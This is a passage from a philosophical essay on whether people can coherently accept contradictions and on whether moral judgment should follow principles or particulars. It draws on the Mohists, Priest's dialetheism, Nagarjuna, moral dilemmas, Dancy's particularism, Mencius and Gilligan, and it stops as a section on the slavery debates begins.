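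Engel thinks the experiments are evidence only about people's rules. Students who looked for a middle way between the mothers and the daughters had noticed the conflict and were trying to reduce it. No study shows an East Asian participant believing that a thing both has and lacks the same property. He also doubts that anyone could believe contradictions on a large scale, because what a thought is about depends partly on its logical relations to other thoughts. If a man said that fish swim in water, immediately denied it and drew no conclusions from either remark, we would struggle to say what he believed about fish.

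This seems right, but showing that the experiments do not test the law of non-contradiction does not show that everyone follows it. Students in Hong Kong spotted contradictions about as well as students at Princeton, which is better evidence that everyone does. Engel also accepts that the groups may differ in the rules they would endorse. A direct test would specify the time and sense of a statement, then ask people whether they believe both the statement and its denial, and separately whether anyone ever should.

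### Oxen and non-oxen

Nisbett and his colleagues also rely on a historical claim, which Engel quotes, that ancient China lacked formal systems of logic and even "a principle of contradiction". The story of the spear and the shield is evidence against this, and the writings of Mozi's later followers in the third century BCE are stronger evidence.

The later Mohists defined *bian*, or disputation, as a contest over a pair of opposed terms. For example, one person calls a thing an ox, the other calls it a non-ox, and the one whose term fits wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohist Canons*, the Mohists used a version of excluded middle to show that at least one of the terms must fit, and a version of non-contradiction to show that at least one must not.

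The Mohists also saw that the two claims in a disputation must be contradictories, not just contraries. In a passage that Fraser translates, one person calls a thing an ox, the other calls it a horse, and both lose. The Mohists say that this is not disputation. A thing may be neither an ox nor a horse, but it has to be either an ox or not an ox.

The Mohists also argued with people outside their own school. Fraser describes competitive disputations at the courts of regional lords and rulers, although Peng and Nisbett mention a lack of proper forums as one barrier to debate in Chinese culture. A text from the period praises debaters who make their meaning clear, so that the winner keeps what he was defending and the loser gains what he was looking for. It condemns those who twist each other's words and compete to be the last to stop talking.

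Nisbett and his colleagues have a stronger case about formal logic. The Mohists did not study deduction or define what it is for one statement to follow from another, and Fraser stresses that they used the laws of logic without making them a subject of study. Other thinkers rejected disputation altogether. *Chinese Logic* explains that the *Zhuangzi* dismisses it on the ground that names have only an arbitrary connection with things. We also can't infer from a few technical passages how ordinary people reasoned, then or now. But people can use a principle without a theory of it, much as they spoke grammatically before there were grammarians. Fraser agrees with the philosopher Chad Hansen that speakers who systematically broke the basic rules of logic would make no sense to anyone.

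### The case for true contradictions

The arguments above defend dialectical reasoners on the grounds that they don't believe contradictions. The philosopher Graham Priest would sometimes defend people who do believe them. He is the best-known advocate of dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. He and Richard Routley coined the term in 1981.

Priest's main evidence is the liar paradox. If the sentence "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, as it says. If it is false, then it is true, because that is what it says. So if every sentence is either true or false, this one is both. Many logicians reply that it is neither. But if "This sentence is not true" is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it says, so it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) reports that logicians have no generally agreed solution. Priest's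 solution is to accept that such sentences are both true and false.

In classical logic, accepting a contradiction would be disastrous, because a contradiction implies everything, including that the moon is made of cheese. Dialetheists therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. In Priest's version, a sentence can be true, false or both. Suppose "Mary is to blame" is both, and "The moon is made of cheese" is just false. The table goes through the steps of the earlier proof, which started with the contradiction about Mary and concluded that the moon is made of cheese.

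| Line of the proof | Is it at least true? |
|---|---|
| Mary is to blame | Yes |
| Mary is not to blame | Yes, because "Mary is to blame" is also false |
| Either Mary is to blame or the moon is made of cheese | Yes, because its first part is true |
| The moon is made of cheese | No |

The last step is invalid because it goes from truths to a plain falsehood. It assumes that if Mary is not to blame, we can cross out the part that says she is. But when a sentence is both true and false, we can't cross it out just because it is false.

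One can use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything without believing that any contradiction is true. For example, if a company's database lists two birthdays for one customer, the software should not draw arbitrary conclusions about other customers. *Semantic Dialetheism* (2004) describes a spectrum of views about contradictions. At one end, philosophers think that reality itself contains contradictory facts. In the middle, they trace true contradictions to the workings of language. At the other end, they think that only our beliefs and theories contain contradictions.

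Dialetheism weakens the error view's argument that a person who accepts a contradiction has ruled out nothing. Someone who thinks the liar sentence is both true and false can still rule out that Brisbane is in Canada. It is harder to explain how a dialetheist disagrees with anyone. If Phoebe calls a marriage wise and her daughter says it is not, we assume she is rejecting Phoebe's opinion. But if the daughter is a dialetheist, she might think the marriage is both wise and not wise. Priest answers that rejecting a claim is a separate act from asserting its negation, although we often use the same words for both. This answer works, but it makes even a simple exchange like this one ambiguous.

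Accepting true contradictions is tolerable only if they are rare, and Priest thinks they are. The blog Love of All Wisdom (2010) points out that he calls them "a priori improbable" and treats inconsistency as a "rational black mark". His view therefore does not support saying, merely to avoid an argument, that Mary both is and is not to blame.

Some proposed examples come closer to ethics. One is that an adolescent both is and is not an adult. In another, a ship's captain begins a wedding in open water and finishes it in port. If one law requires the ship to be in open water throughout, and an equally authoritative law requires this only at the beginning, the groom seems to be both married and not married. Both examples have a less drastic description. The adolescent may be grown up in some respects and not in others, and the groom is married under one law and unmarried under the other until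 a court decides. The wedding might still worry a constructivist about morality. If moral rules come from what people would agree to, the constructivist has to ask whether people could agree to rules that clash.

### Do Buddhist and Jain texts say this?

Ancient Indian philosophers usually considered four possibilities for a statement: true, false, both or neither. Jain philosophers also combined these, so that a statement might be just true and also both true and false. Around the second century CE, Nagarjuna, who founded the Madhyamaka school of Buddhism, wrote that everything is real and not real, both real and not real, and neither. He also taught that all things are empty, meaning that nothing exists independently of other things. This seems to be the ultimate truth about the world, but it also seems to imply that there is no ultimate truth.

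In *Nāgārjuna and the Limits of Thought* (2003), Garfield and Priest argue that Nāgārjuna found true contradictions at the limits of thought, where we try to describe reality as a whole, and that it was rational for him to endorse them. *The Way of the Dialetheist* (2008), which they wrote with Yasuo Deguchi, extends the claim to some, but not all, other contradictions in Buddhist texts.

Critics have several ways of reading the contradictions out of the texts:

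- Nagarjuna himself appeals to non-contradiction. Kardaš, in *Some (critical) remarks on Priest's dialetheist reading of Nāgārjuna*, cites a verse which says that an agent cannot be both existent and non-existent, because the two are mutually contradictory.
- A contradictory form may signal a false assumption. Someone who has never smoked has neither stopped smoking nor carried on. *Contradiction In Madhyamaka Buddhist Argumentation* (2006) suggests that Buddhist statements of this sort can imply that, strictly speaking, they have no subject matter.
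- "Not" may not always form a contradiction. Koji Tanaka makes this point about the Japanese Zen master Dogen in a special issue on Buddhism and contradiction, University of Hawai‘i Press' *Philosophy East and West, vol. 63, no. 3* (2013).
- The statements may carry unspoken qualifications. The Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa added them to Madhyamaka texts, and Jains traditionally prefaced each of their verdicts with a word meaning "in some respect".

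Nagarjuna often refutes opponents by deriving contradictions from their views, which also looks awkward for Garfield and Priest. They can reply that most contradictions are false, so deriving one is usually a good objection. This reply is coherent, but it means Nagarjuna's practice fits both readings. The dialetheist reading of Chinese Buddhism is less developed. In *A Mountain by Any Other Name*, Deguchi, Garfield and Priest (2014) maintain that Chan, the Chinese form of Zen, kept the features of emptiness that produce true contradictions, but say that showing this in detail is too big a task for their reply.

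The dispute is about the nature of reality as a whole, so a Buddhist who believes that emptiness is itself empty has no special reason to think that Mary both owes her daughter an apology and does not owe her one.

### From a dilemma to a contradiction

Ruth's two duties raise a separate problem, because philosophers can derive a contradiction from them using a few plausible principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both. In a genuine dilemma, neither duty overrides the other. Ruth's case probably isn't a genuine dilemma, since a frightened nephew in a hospital matters more than a coaching session.

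Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case. A student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French forces. But he was living with his mother and was her one consolation. Suppose that he ought to stay and also ought to join. That is not yet a contradiction, because the denial of "he ought to stay" is "it is not the case that he ought to stay", and nobody has asserted that. The usual derivation adds two principles:

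1. He ought to stay with his mother.
2. He ought to join the Free French.
3. He cannot do both.
4. If a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, that person ought to do both. (Philosophers call this agglomeration.)
5. If a person ought to do something, that person can do it. ("Ought" implies "can".)
6. So he ought to stay and join. (From 1, 2 and 4)
7. So it is not the case that he ought to stay and join. (From 3 and 5)

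A second derivation uses neither agglomeration nor "ought" implies "can". If he ought to stay, and staying means not joining, then it seems he ought not to join. But he also ought to join, so morality both requires and forbids the same act. Most philosophers think this is impossible.

### Ways out

One way to avoid the contradiction is to assume, as Kant, Mill and the British philosopher W. D. Ross did, that genuine dilemmas do not exist. Often one duty clearly outweighs the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a person should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad. But no fixed ranking of duties will settle every case. Although preventing harm matters more than keeping a promise in Plato's example, an important promise can outweigh a trivial harm. A ranking also cannot help when both duties come from the same rule. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*,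 a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses.

Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist say that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other. Most people reason this way about smaller cases. For example, someone who can afford to support only one of several good charities does nothing wrong by picking one. This answer is less comforting in Sophie's case, where every option looks forbidden. But those who deny dilemmas can fairly reply that such cases don't disprove their view, because not knowing which duty overrides the other does not show that neither does.

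Thomas Nagel offered a more general argument that moral dilemmas exist. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, he held that values come from different sources and cannot always be compared, so some conflicts may have no resolution. But if the student's two options cannot be compared, perhaps he may choose either. Nagel's argument needs a further reason to think that the student must do both.

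Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen accepted that moral dilemmas are possible and rejected agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Their rejection has some independent support, because reasons don't always combine. A doctor can have good reason to prescribe one drug and good reason to prescribe another, but no reason to prescribe them together, because the combination is poisonous. A critic will answer that an overall duty is more than a reason, and that a doctor who ought, all things considered, to prescribe each drug ought to prescribe both, and so poison the patient.

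E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead took dilemmas to show that "ought" does not imply "can". One might say that someone who has gambled away the rent still ought to pay the landlord, even if he has no money left. The usual reply is that he still owes the money, but what he ought to do now is explain himself and start saving.

The second derivation works even if either principle is given up. Defenders of dilemmas usually block it by denying that a duty to do something implies a duty to do whatever that thing involves. The principle they deny has a well-known odd consequence. If I ought to bandage an injured man, and I can't do so unless someone is injured, it seems to follow that someone ought to be injured. Defenders could instead accept that morality can require and forbid the same act, but even Lemmon thought this would leave the logic of duty with little but truisms and paradoxes.

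A dialetheist can also accept the contradiction and use a paraconsistent logic to stop it from entailing every other claim. On that view, it both is and is not the case that the student ought to stay and join. Priest would consider this coherent, but it seems worse than the other options, each of which gives up only one disputed principle about duty. This one gives up the law of non-contradiction, which has held up nearly everywhere, and the student still doesn't know whether to stay or join.

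Dilemmas therefore give the error view little support. A person who believes that dilemmas exist contradicts herself only if she also accepts all the principles in one of the derivations, and she can consistently reject one of them. But she needs a reason for rejecting it other than the dilemmas themselves, or she and her opponents will be at a standoff.

### Codes that conflict without contradiction

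Ruth Barcan Marcus, a logician, argued in 1980 that moral dilemmas don't show a fault in the moral code that produces them. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there.

A defense lawyer may have to keep her client's confidences and also tell the court if her client lies under oath. If a client confides that he lied under oath, she cannot obey both rules. The rules are still consistent, because she could always obey both in a world where clients never lie under oath. "Always keep secrets" and "never keep secrets" are inconsistent, because no one could obey both in any world with secrets to keep.

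Marcus's definition answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is easy to satisfy. A family that told its children always to obey their mother and always to obey their grandmother would meet it, since the two women might happen to agree. Knowing that the conflict would not arise in a better world does not help the lawyer, or a child whose mother and grandmother disagree, decide what to do. Kant, Mill and Ross wanted a theory to tell a person which acts are required, permitted or forbidden in the situation at hand, and a consistent code can fail to do that.

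Still, a person who continues to accept both rules has a reason to act before they conflict. Marcus thought people should arrange their lives and institutions to make such conflicts rarer. The lawyer can warn new clients about what she would have to disclose, and Ruth can be more careful about making promises for her evenings during exam season.

Conflicts between two people are easier still to reconcile with logic. Suppose Phoebe ought to do all she can to stop her daughter's marriage, which she has good reason to fear, and her daughter ought to go ahead with it. They cannot both succeed, but no contradiction follows, because agglomeration combines only the duties of one person, and nobody here has a duty both to prevent the marriage and to enter into it. Someone can therefore say that mother and daughter are each doing what they should without making a logical mistake, even if that person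 is wrong about marriage.

The line between a conflict within one person and a conflict between several people is not always sharp. Alexander Dietz describes a small group that ought to save two strangers and can do so only if every member helps. At the same moment, one member ought to save her own child. Both the group and the member can make choices, and their duties conflict even though she belongs to the group.

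### What guilt shows

Williams and Marcus also defended dilemmas by appealing to how people feel afterward. If Sartre's student joins the Free French, he will probably feel guilty about leaving his mother, and if he stays he will probably feel guilty about the war. Philosophers call such feelings moral residue. The argument is short:

1. Whichever option he chooses, it will be appropriate for him to feel guilty.
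2. Guilt is appropriate only if a person has done something wrong.
3. So whichever option he chooses, he will have done something wrong.

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, is among those who object that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad, but the appropriate feeling might be regret, which doesn't require believing that one has done wrong. Edmund Santurri gives the example of a battlefield medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anesthetic. She will bitterly regret the pain she causes, while rightly believing that she did what she should. Regret can be as intense as guilt, so the strength of the student's feeling doesn't show which of the two he ought to feel. To know that, we would first have to know whether he had broken a duty.

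Others question whether guilt always requires wrongdoing. In McConnell's example, Bill is driving carefully through a village when a seven-year-old boy sleds under his car and dies. Bill had the right of way and could not have seen the boy. He feels guilty anyway, and most of us would be disturbed if he calmly said he had nothing to apologize for. His guilt may be fitting even though he did nothing wrong, or it may be mistaken but reflect well on him. Either way, guilt is poor evidence of a broken duty. It may be a largely automatic response to doing something that is normally wrong, which would explain why people feel it even when the act was justified.

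Lisa Tessman gives defenders of dilemmas a better argument, because it does not start from feelings. She holds that breaking some moral requirements causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If two such requirements conflict, whoever faces them will fail. Sophie's case is the most plausible example. An opponent can agree that nothing makes up for her child's death and still attribute all the wrongdoing to the guard, which seems to me the more natural view.

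The residue argument does draw attention to what we may still owe after one duty outweighs another, which a person can miss by treating a moral conflict as a contradiction to remove. When two statements contradict each other and one turns out to be false, we can forget it, but we can't forget a duty just because another outweighs it. Ross thought that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to whoever was relying on the promise. So Ruth should go to the hospital, and she does no wrong by going, but she should also call Omar, apologize, and ask whether a colleague could take him through the material before morning.

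## Whether moral judgment should follow principles or particulars

Ruth went to the hospital because she saw that her frightened nephew mattered more that evening than a coaching session. She did not consult a rule, and no sensible ranking would put relatives ahead of students every time. Moral particularists think good judgment generally works this way and deny that morality depends on principles, while generalists such as Kant and Mill think it does. If particularists are right, people who study the whole situation will get closer to moral truth than people who look for the rule that applies, which is a serious problem for the error view.

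This argument combines two claims. One is that whether a fact counts for or against an act depends on the rest of the case. The other is that a person with a trained eye notices what matters more reliably than a person applying a rule. Someone could accept that reasons vary with the case and still want people to follow simple rules, because people judge cases so badly. A trained eye can also be useful where everything follows fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that a person may just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules determine what is grammatical.

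### A reason that changes sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, argues from what he calls holism about reasons. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he imagines borrowing a book from someone, which is normally a reason to give it back to that person. Then he discovers that the lender stole it from the library. Dancy thinks he now has no reason at all to return it to the lender, not just a stronger reason to take it to the library. His argument runs roughly as follows:

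1. A fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason for it, or a reason against it, in another.
2. This could happen with any reason.
3. A moral principle of the usual kind gives a fact the same significance in every case. Ross, for example, thought that having promised to do something always counts in favor of doing it.
4. So principles of this kind are unreliable, even if they only list considerations and leave the verdict open.
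5. People nevertheless often know what they have reason to do.
6. So moral judgment does not depend on principles.

Dancy names the ways circumstances affect a reason. If a dinner guest thinks of a funny remark, its humor is usually a reason to make it, but a lot depends on the company.

| Circumstance | Effect on the reason to make the remark | Dancy's term |
|---|---|---|
| The other guests will enjoy it | Its being funny can count as a reason | Enabler |
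| It is also offensive | Its being funny is no longer a reason | Defeater |
| The mood is too somber | Its being funny counts for more | Intensifier |
| Everyone has been joking for hours | Its being funny counts for less | Attenuator |

Defeating a reason is different from outweighing it. Ruth's promise to Omar still counted even though her nephew's accident outweighed it, so she owed Omar a call. If she had promised to help him cheat, the promise would arguably have given her no reason to turn up, and she would have owed him nothing for staying away.

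Some philosophers reply that Dancy describes only part of each reason. They say the whole reason to return the book is that it was borrowed from someone with a right to it, which always counts in favor of returning it. But if a reason includes every relevant circumstance, the same reason hardly ever recurs, and people rarely have all of it in mind when they act.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have a better reply, which is that principles can mention circumstances too. For example, under the principle "Having borrowed something is a reason to return it to the lender, unless the lender had no right to it", the same fact is a reason in one case and not in another. They argue that Kant held a view of this sort. For him, making someone happy counts in an act's favor if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

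Dancy answers that if reasons vary in this way, a principle that happened to fit every case would be a "cosmic accident". That doesn't seem true of the principle about borrowing. We return things because their owners have a right to them, so anyone who understands the practice could predict the exception. Dancy's conclusion also requires that the exceptions never run out, which does not follow from holism about reasons.

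The premise that any reason could count for an act in one case and against it in another is also doubtful. In his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity defends a weaker particularism, on which some considerations change direction from case to case and others never do. It is hard to think of a case in which a dog's pain would not count against causing it. The philosopher Selim Berker questions what particularists mean by a reason. They say a reason "counts in favor" of an act, but they also seem committed to denying that anyone could state how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker thinks that without some account of how they combine, "counting in favor" is only a metaphor.

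### Two kinds of holism

Holism about reasons has little to do with holistic reasoning. The first is a philosophical thesis about what makes facts matter, and the second is a habit of attention that psychologists measure. A tax lawyer who believes that every deduction depends on a dozen conditions, and checks them one at a time, accepts something like Dancy's thesis but reasons analytically. A utilitarian who tries to consider everyone an act might affect reasons holistically but rejects that thesis, because he thinks a given amount of happiness counts the same wherever it occurs.

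The thesis gives the habit some support, because if a circumstance can reverse a reason, people who ignore the setting will sometimes miss the reversal. But a person can attend to many circumstances and still pick the wrong ones, just as people who commit the attribution error pick the wrong explanation. The habit does not support the thesis, because even if Brazilians and Chinese people notice relationships more than Americans do, it doesn't follow that relationships change what anyone has reason to do. The cross-cultural experiments also did not test whether holistic reasoners are better at spotting defeaters, which is what a particularist would most want to know.

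### Why virtue might not fit in a rulebook

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that moral principles always have further exceptions. On his account, a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and needs no further motive to act. But sometimes what matters most is respecting one person's right, even though doing so will upset someone else. A person who always spared people's feelings would get such cases wrong, so real kindness also requires a sense of fairness. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single sensitivity to what situations require.

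He then argues that nobody could write down what this sensitivity detects. However subtle a code of conduct is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike even its author as wrong. This can happen without the author changing their mind, because the code never fully captured what they thought.

McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that without a formula, a person who claims to judge consistently is just making up each answer. A pupil learning to add 2 correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, believing that this is the same as before. Neither the pupil's earlier answers nor the words "add 2", which the pupil evidently understood in an unusual way, ruled this out. People agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. McDowell argues that if arithmetic depends on such a sense,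 then openly depending on one does not make moral judgment less rational.

The example of adding 2 defends judgment without a formula, but it does not show that morality lacks one. McDowell accepts that there is a rule for adding 2, and people follow it very well. If the example counted against moral principles, it would count equally against those of logic, and a Kantian would be happy with moral principles as secure as those. The claim that no moral code could be complete therefore rests mainly on the experience of finding exceptions. According to *Virtues and rules*, attacking rule-based ethics as "mechanical" is one of the best-known moves in contemporary philosophy, but a generalist can reply that nobody has to apply rules mechanically.

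McDowell is more persuasive about how people see situations. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for the friend explains this only if we also understand why the friend's trouble stood out and the party did not. McDowell thinks the important fact silences competing considerations for a virtuous person, so the party is no reason at all to leave the friend. This is more plausible for a party than for a promise. If the accident had completely silenced Omar's claim on Ruth, she would have had no reason to phone him. McDowell could answer that it silenced the promise only as a reason to stay away from the hospital.

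None of this is strong evidence that trained judgment is better than rules. People also judge cases they have only imagined, where there is nothing to perceive. In other fields, comparisons of expert judgment with simple rules often favor the rules. Those comparisons mostly concern predictions that researchers can check later, such as whether a patient will relapse, so they don't settle the matter for ethics. But they do place some burden of proof on anyone who trusts trained perception.

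### The drowning sister-in-law

Confucian philosophers discussed a similar problem in the fourth century BCE. The *Mencius*, a record of the philosopher Mencius's teachings, includes his debate with a courtier called Chunyu Kun, which van Els (2021) translates in *Moral Beauty and the Beast*. Chunyu Kun asks whether ritual propriety forbids men and women to touch when they hand things to each other, and Mencius says it does. Chunyu Kun then asks whether Mencius would use his hand to save his drowning sister-in-law. Mencius replies that only a beast would not. The ban on touching is ritual propriety, and saving her by hand is *quan*, which literally means "weighing" and which translators render as "discretion" or "expedience".

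Chunyu Kun then asks why Mencius doesn't rescue the world, which is also drowning. Mencius answers that one rescues the world with the Way, the right way to live and govern, and asks whether Chunyu Kun wants him to do it with his hand.

Scholars have understood *quan* in at least three ways: as an exception to a rule, as a ranking of rules, or as judgment without rules.

Goldin, in *The Theme of the Primacy of the Situation in Classical Chinese Philosophy*, takes *quan* to be the setting aside, in an emergency, of a norm that is otherwise binding, so touching a sister-in-law who is not drowning is still wrong. A later Confucian text, the *Gongyang Commentary*, has rules for such exceptions. It allows *quan* only in matters of life and death, and only if the person who uses it harms no one else. It praises a minister whose captors ordered him to replace his lord with a puppet. He obeyed, because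 refusing would have meant his lord's death and his state's destruction, and the lord might later return to power.

Van Els finds a hierarchy in which people may break a particular ritual rule if keeping it would have worse consequences, but may never compromise the Way or the integrity of the person who embodies it. He uses this to explain a puzzling passage in which Mencius seems unwilling to ask a king a second time to open the granaries during a famine. On van Els's reading, begging a ruler who had not acted properly on his earlier advice would have lost Mencius his standing as an adviser, and with it the chance to help more people later. If that is right, saving lives does not always come first. Mencius also has no fixed ranking of food and ritual. Elsewhere he grants that a starving man may neglect a minor ritual, but denies that he may twist his brother's arm to steal his food.

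The best evidence for judgment without rules comes from other cases. Ritual required the legendary king Shun to inform his parents before he married, but he did not, because they would have stopped him. Mencius approved, even though nobody was in danger. Confucius told one student to put what he learned into practice immediately, and another to consult his father and elder brother first. He explained that the first student was timid and the second was rash. Goldin notes that Confucius declined to offer the kind of rule a Western philosopher might extract from this, such as that teachers should correct each student's excesses. Liang (2023) argues that *quan* is a holistic process that combines impersonal weighing with attention to what is appropriate for the particular person.

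Taken alone, the story of the sister-in-law best fits the idea of an exception to a rule. Mencius affirms the rule before he departs from it, and he condemns without qualification anyone who would let her drown. The other passages suggest that he had no complete list of exceptions and relied on judgment to find them. He is therefore not a strict generalist, but he is not a thorough particularist either, because he starts from rules and holds that nobody may bend the Way.

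The story is also compatible with both Dancy's view and his critics'. A generalist can add an exception to the rule, so that men and women must not touch except to save a life. Dancy can say that the woman's danger defeats the reason not to touch her. That seems more accurate than saying it outweighs the reason, since nobody supposes the man owes her an apology afterward.

### Kohlberg's ladder and Gilligan's objection

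The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning matures by becoming more abstract. Starting with boys in the Chicago area in the 1950s, he asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife. The druggist wanted ten times what the drug cost to make and refused to lower the price or let Heinz pay later. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not whether they approved of stealing, and arranged those reasons in six stages.

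| Stage | What people appeal to |
|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment |
| 2 | Their own interests and fair exchange |
| 3 | The expectations and approval of people close to them |
| 4 | Law and social order |
| 5 | Basic rights and rules that people could agree to |
| 6 | Universal principles of justice |

In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued that his scale measured only one kind of moral maturity. She compared two eleven-year-olds. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money, and he likened the dilemma to a math problem. Amy thought Heinz should find another way, such as a loan, because if he stole the drug he might go to jail and be unable to look after his wife. She wanted the people involved to talk it through. Amy scored about a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought Amy was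 reasoning from an ethic of care, which concerns maintaining relationships and responding to need, and develops along its own path.

Amy's answer has a weakness, because in the story Heinz has already tried to borrow the money and pleaded with the druggist. Like Luria's peasants, she in effect declined to accept the premises. But in real life, looking for an option nobody has mentioned is often the best response to a dilemma, and nobody can get credit for it on a test that fixes the options. Asking what Heinz should do if every alternative failed would have been fairer to both children.

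Women used care reasoning slightly more than men, and men used justice reasoning slightly more than women, in the 113 studies that Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined in 2000. The differences were 0.28 of a standard deviation for care and 0.19 for justice. At that size, a randomly chosen woman would score higher on care than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, and the man would score higher on justice about 55% of the time. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that the evidence did not strongly support the idea that women mainly reason by care and men by justice, which is how many readers had understood Gilligan. Earlier reviews had also found that men and women rarely differed in their stage on Kohlberg's scale.

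These results count against a division between the sexes, but they don't show whether Kohlberg ranked care too low. Showing that people pass through the stages in order would not have been enough to justify his ranking, because people may reason more abstractly as they grow older because schools reward it. Care is also not the same as particularism, since "look after those who depend on you" is a principle.

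Both made concessions. Gilligan wrote that the different voice was defined by its theme, not by gender. Kohlberg accepted that care and responsibility belong to morality and that she had broadened the subject. He and his colleagues also dropped the sixth stage from their scoring manual because hardly anyone they interviewed had reached it.

### Trust

The philosopher Brad Hooker argues that even if particularists are right about reasons, it would be bad if everyone lived as they recommend. People cooperate because they can predict one another. Omar arranged his evening around Ruth's promise, and he would have been less willing if she had said she would decide at six o'clock whether promises mattered that day.

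Dancy replies that people can rely on one another to act well without moral principles, just as they can to act sensibly without principles of rationality. A review of his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts a generalist, Gerry, with a particularist, Patty. Gerry is predictable because he accepts certain principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. Dancy's reply is fair for friends who know each other's judgment, but weaker for strangers, who know that promises bind without knowing what else Patty will think relevant.

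Generalists also become harder to predict each time they answer Dancy's examples by adding an exception to a principle or allowing more judgment in applying it. "Keep your promises unless something sufficiently important comes up" is closer to the truth than "Keep your promises," but it is harder to rely on and leaves Omar little better off than if he were dealing with Patty.

### Favoritism

Appeals to context can also excuse favoritism. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, a governor describes a man so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, uprightness means that fathers and sons cover up for each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* connects this with the Confucian view that everyone deserves moral concern but people owe more of it to their relatives. Mozi objected that exclusive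 concern for one's own leads powerful families to prey on weaker ones.

People who favor their family can still be consistent, because they can universalize that preference as Hare requires. The greater danger is special pleading, in which people bend a judgment in their own favor while sincerely believing that they are judging the case on its merits. If Ruth raised her nephew's mark, she might tell herself that she alone knew how much he understood.

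McKeever and Ridge think principles help because people can adopt them before they are tempted. A teacher who has announced that she never marks relatives' exams will find it harder to persuade herself that this year is special. Dancy instead recommends looking again, as hard as one can, at whether one's own case really differs from other people's. He admits that this can fail but says that principles can too. His remedy seems weaker, since Ruth would look again with the same affection that misled her before. McDowell himself warns that selfish fantasy distorts people's view of what morality requires, and he recommends humility, which may be a good reason to make some decisions in advance.

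Principles do not guarantee fairness, however. "Fathers and sons should cover up for each other" is a rule, and following it would protect the thief every time. Someone who looked closely at the case might notice that the sheep's owner was poor. Particularists also point out that people who rely on principles can become rigid. Dancy describes someone who refuses to make an obviously right decision because it would not match an earlier one. David McNaughton, another particularist, calls principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", but that is too strong if they help people resist temptation even occasionally.

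### What each side has conceded

The two sides now disagree less than their slogans suggest. Dancy allows that some facts have a default significance. Pain, for example, is bad unless something explains why it isn't. Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who sympathize with particularism, accept generalizations that hold under normal conditions. On their view, lying is normally wrong but may be harmless in a game of bluff. Other particularists grant that being just always counts in an act's favor, although Dancy does not.

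Generalists have conceded at least as much. McKeever and Ridge agree with Dancy that reasons may vary with context. Many generalists also distinguish a principle that explains why acts are right from a rule people can use. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market but is useless as advice. Even usable principles often need judgment. A teacher who accepts that she should match work to her students' abilities still has to decide how hard is too hard for Omar.

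The main remaining disagreement is whether a good judge must be relying on principles without knowing it. McKeever and Ridge argue that a wise person can judge correctly in a full range of new situations, and that this would be impossible unless a limited number of considerations and defeaters worked in regular ways. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, objects that people often gain knowledge in other fields without such principles, and that the argument assumes more wisdom than anyone needs. Ruth can be a sound judge of exams, promises and frightened nephews even if she would misjudge some situation nobody has yet imagined.

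## Which reasoning style has led to better judgments

We can call Ruth a sound judge only if we have some way to check her judgments, but nobody can look up whether she should have broken her promise to Omar. Researchers comparing how well different styles of reasoning work therefore have to use stand-ins for moral accuracy.

One way to judge which reasoning style worked better is to use later moral consensus as a proxy for correctness. Almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, so we can study how the people who recognized this at the time reasoned. This method works only for questions that have since been settled, and it assumes they were settled correctly. It also favors dramatic cases in which one side was terribly wrong. Disputes that ended in a sensible compromise are less famous, so studying famous disputes tends to make compromise look bad.

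Factual accuracy is easier to check than moral judgment. What a government ought to do may depend on whether a war is coming, and in a year or two everyone will know. But someone can predict exactly whom a policy will hurt and not care. Researchers also look at how people handle disputes, such as whether two opponents can agree on anything. Agreement is usually worth having, but two people can agree on something false, or agree at the expense of someone left out of the discussion.

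### Four positions on slavery

In *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America* (1994), the psychologists Philip Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson measured the integrative complexity of American statesmen's words in the years before the Civil War. Integrative complexity has two parts. Differentiation means recognizing more than one legitimate point of view or dimension of a problem, and integration means relating these to one another, for example by explaining a trade-off. On the usual scale, which Kugler and Coleman describe in *Get Complicated* (2020), a passage scores 1 if it shows neither, 3 if it shows only differentiation, 5 if it shows both, and 7 if it also has an overarching principle that explains how the parts fit together.

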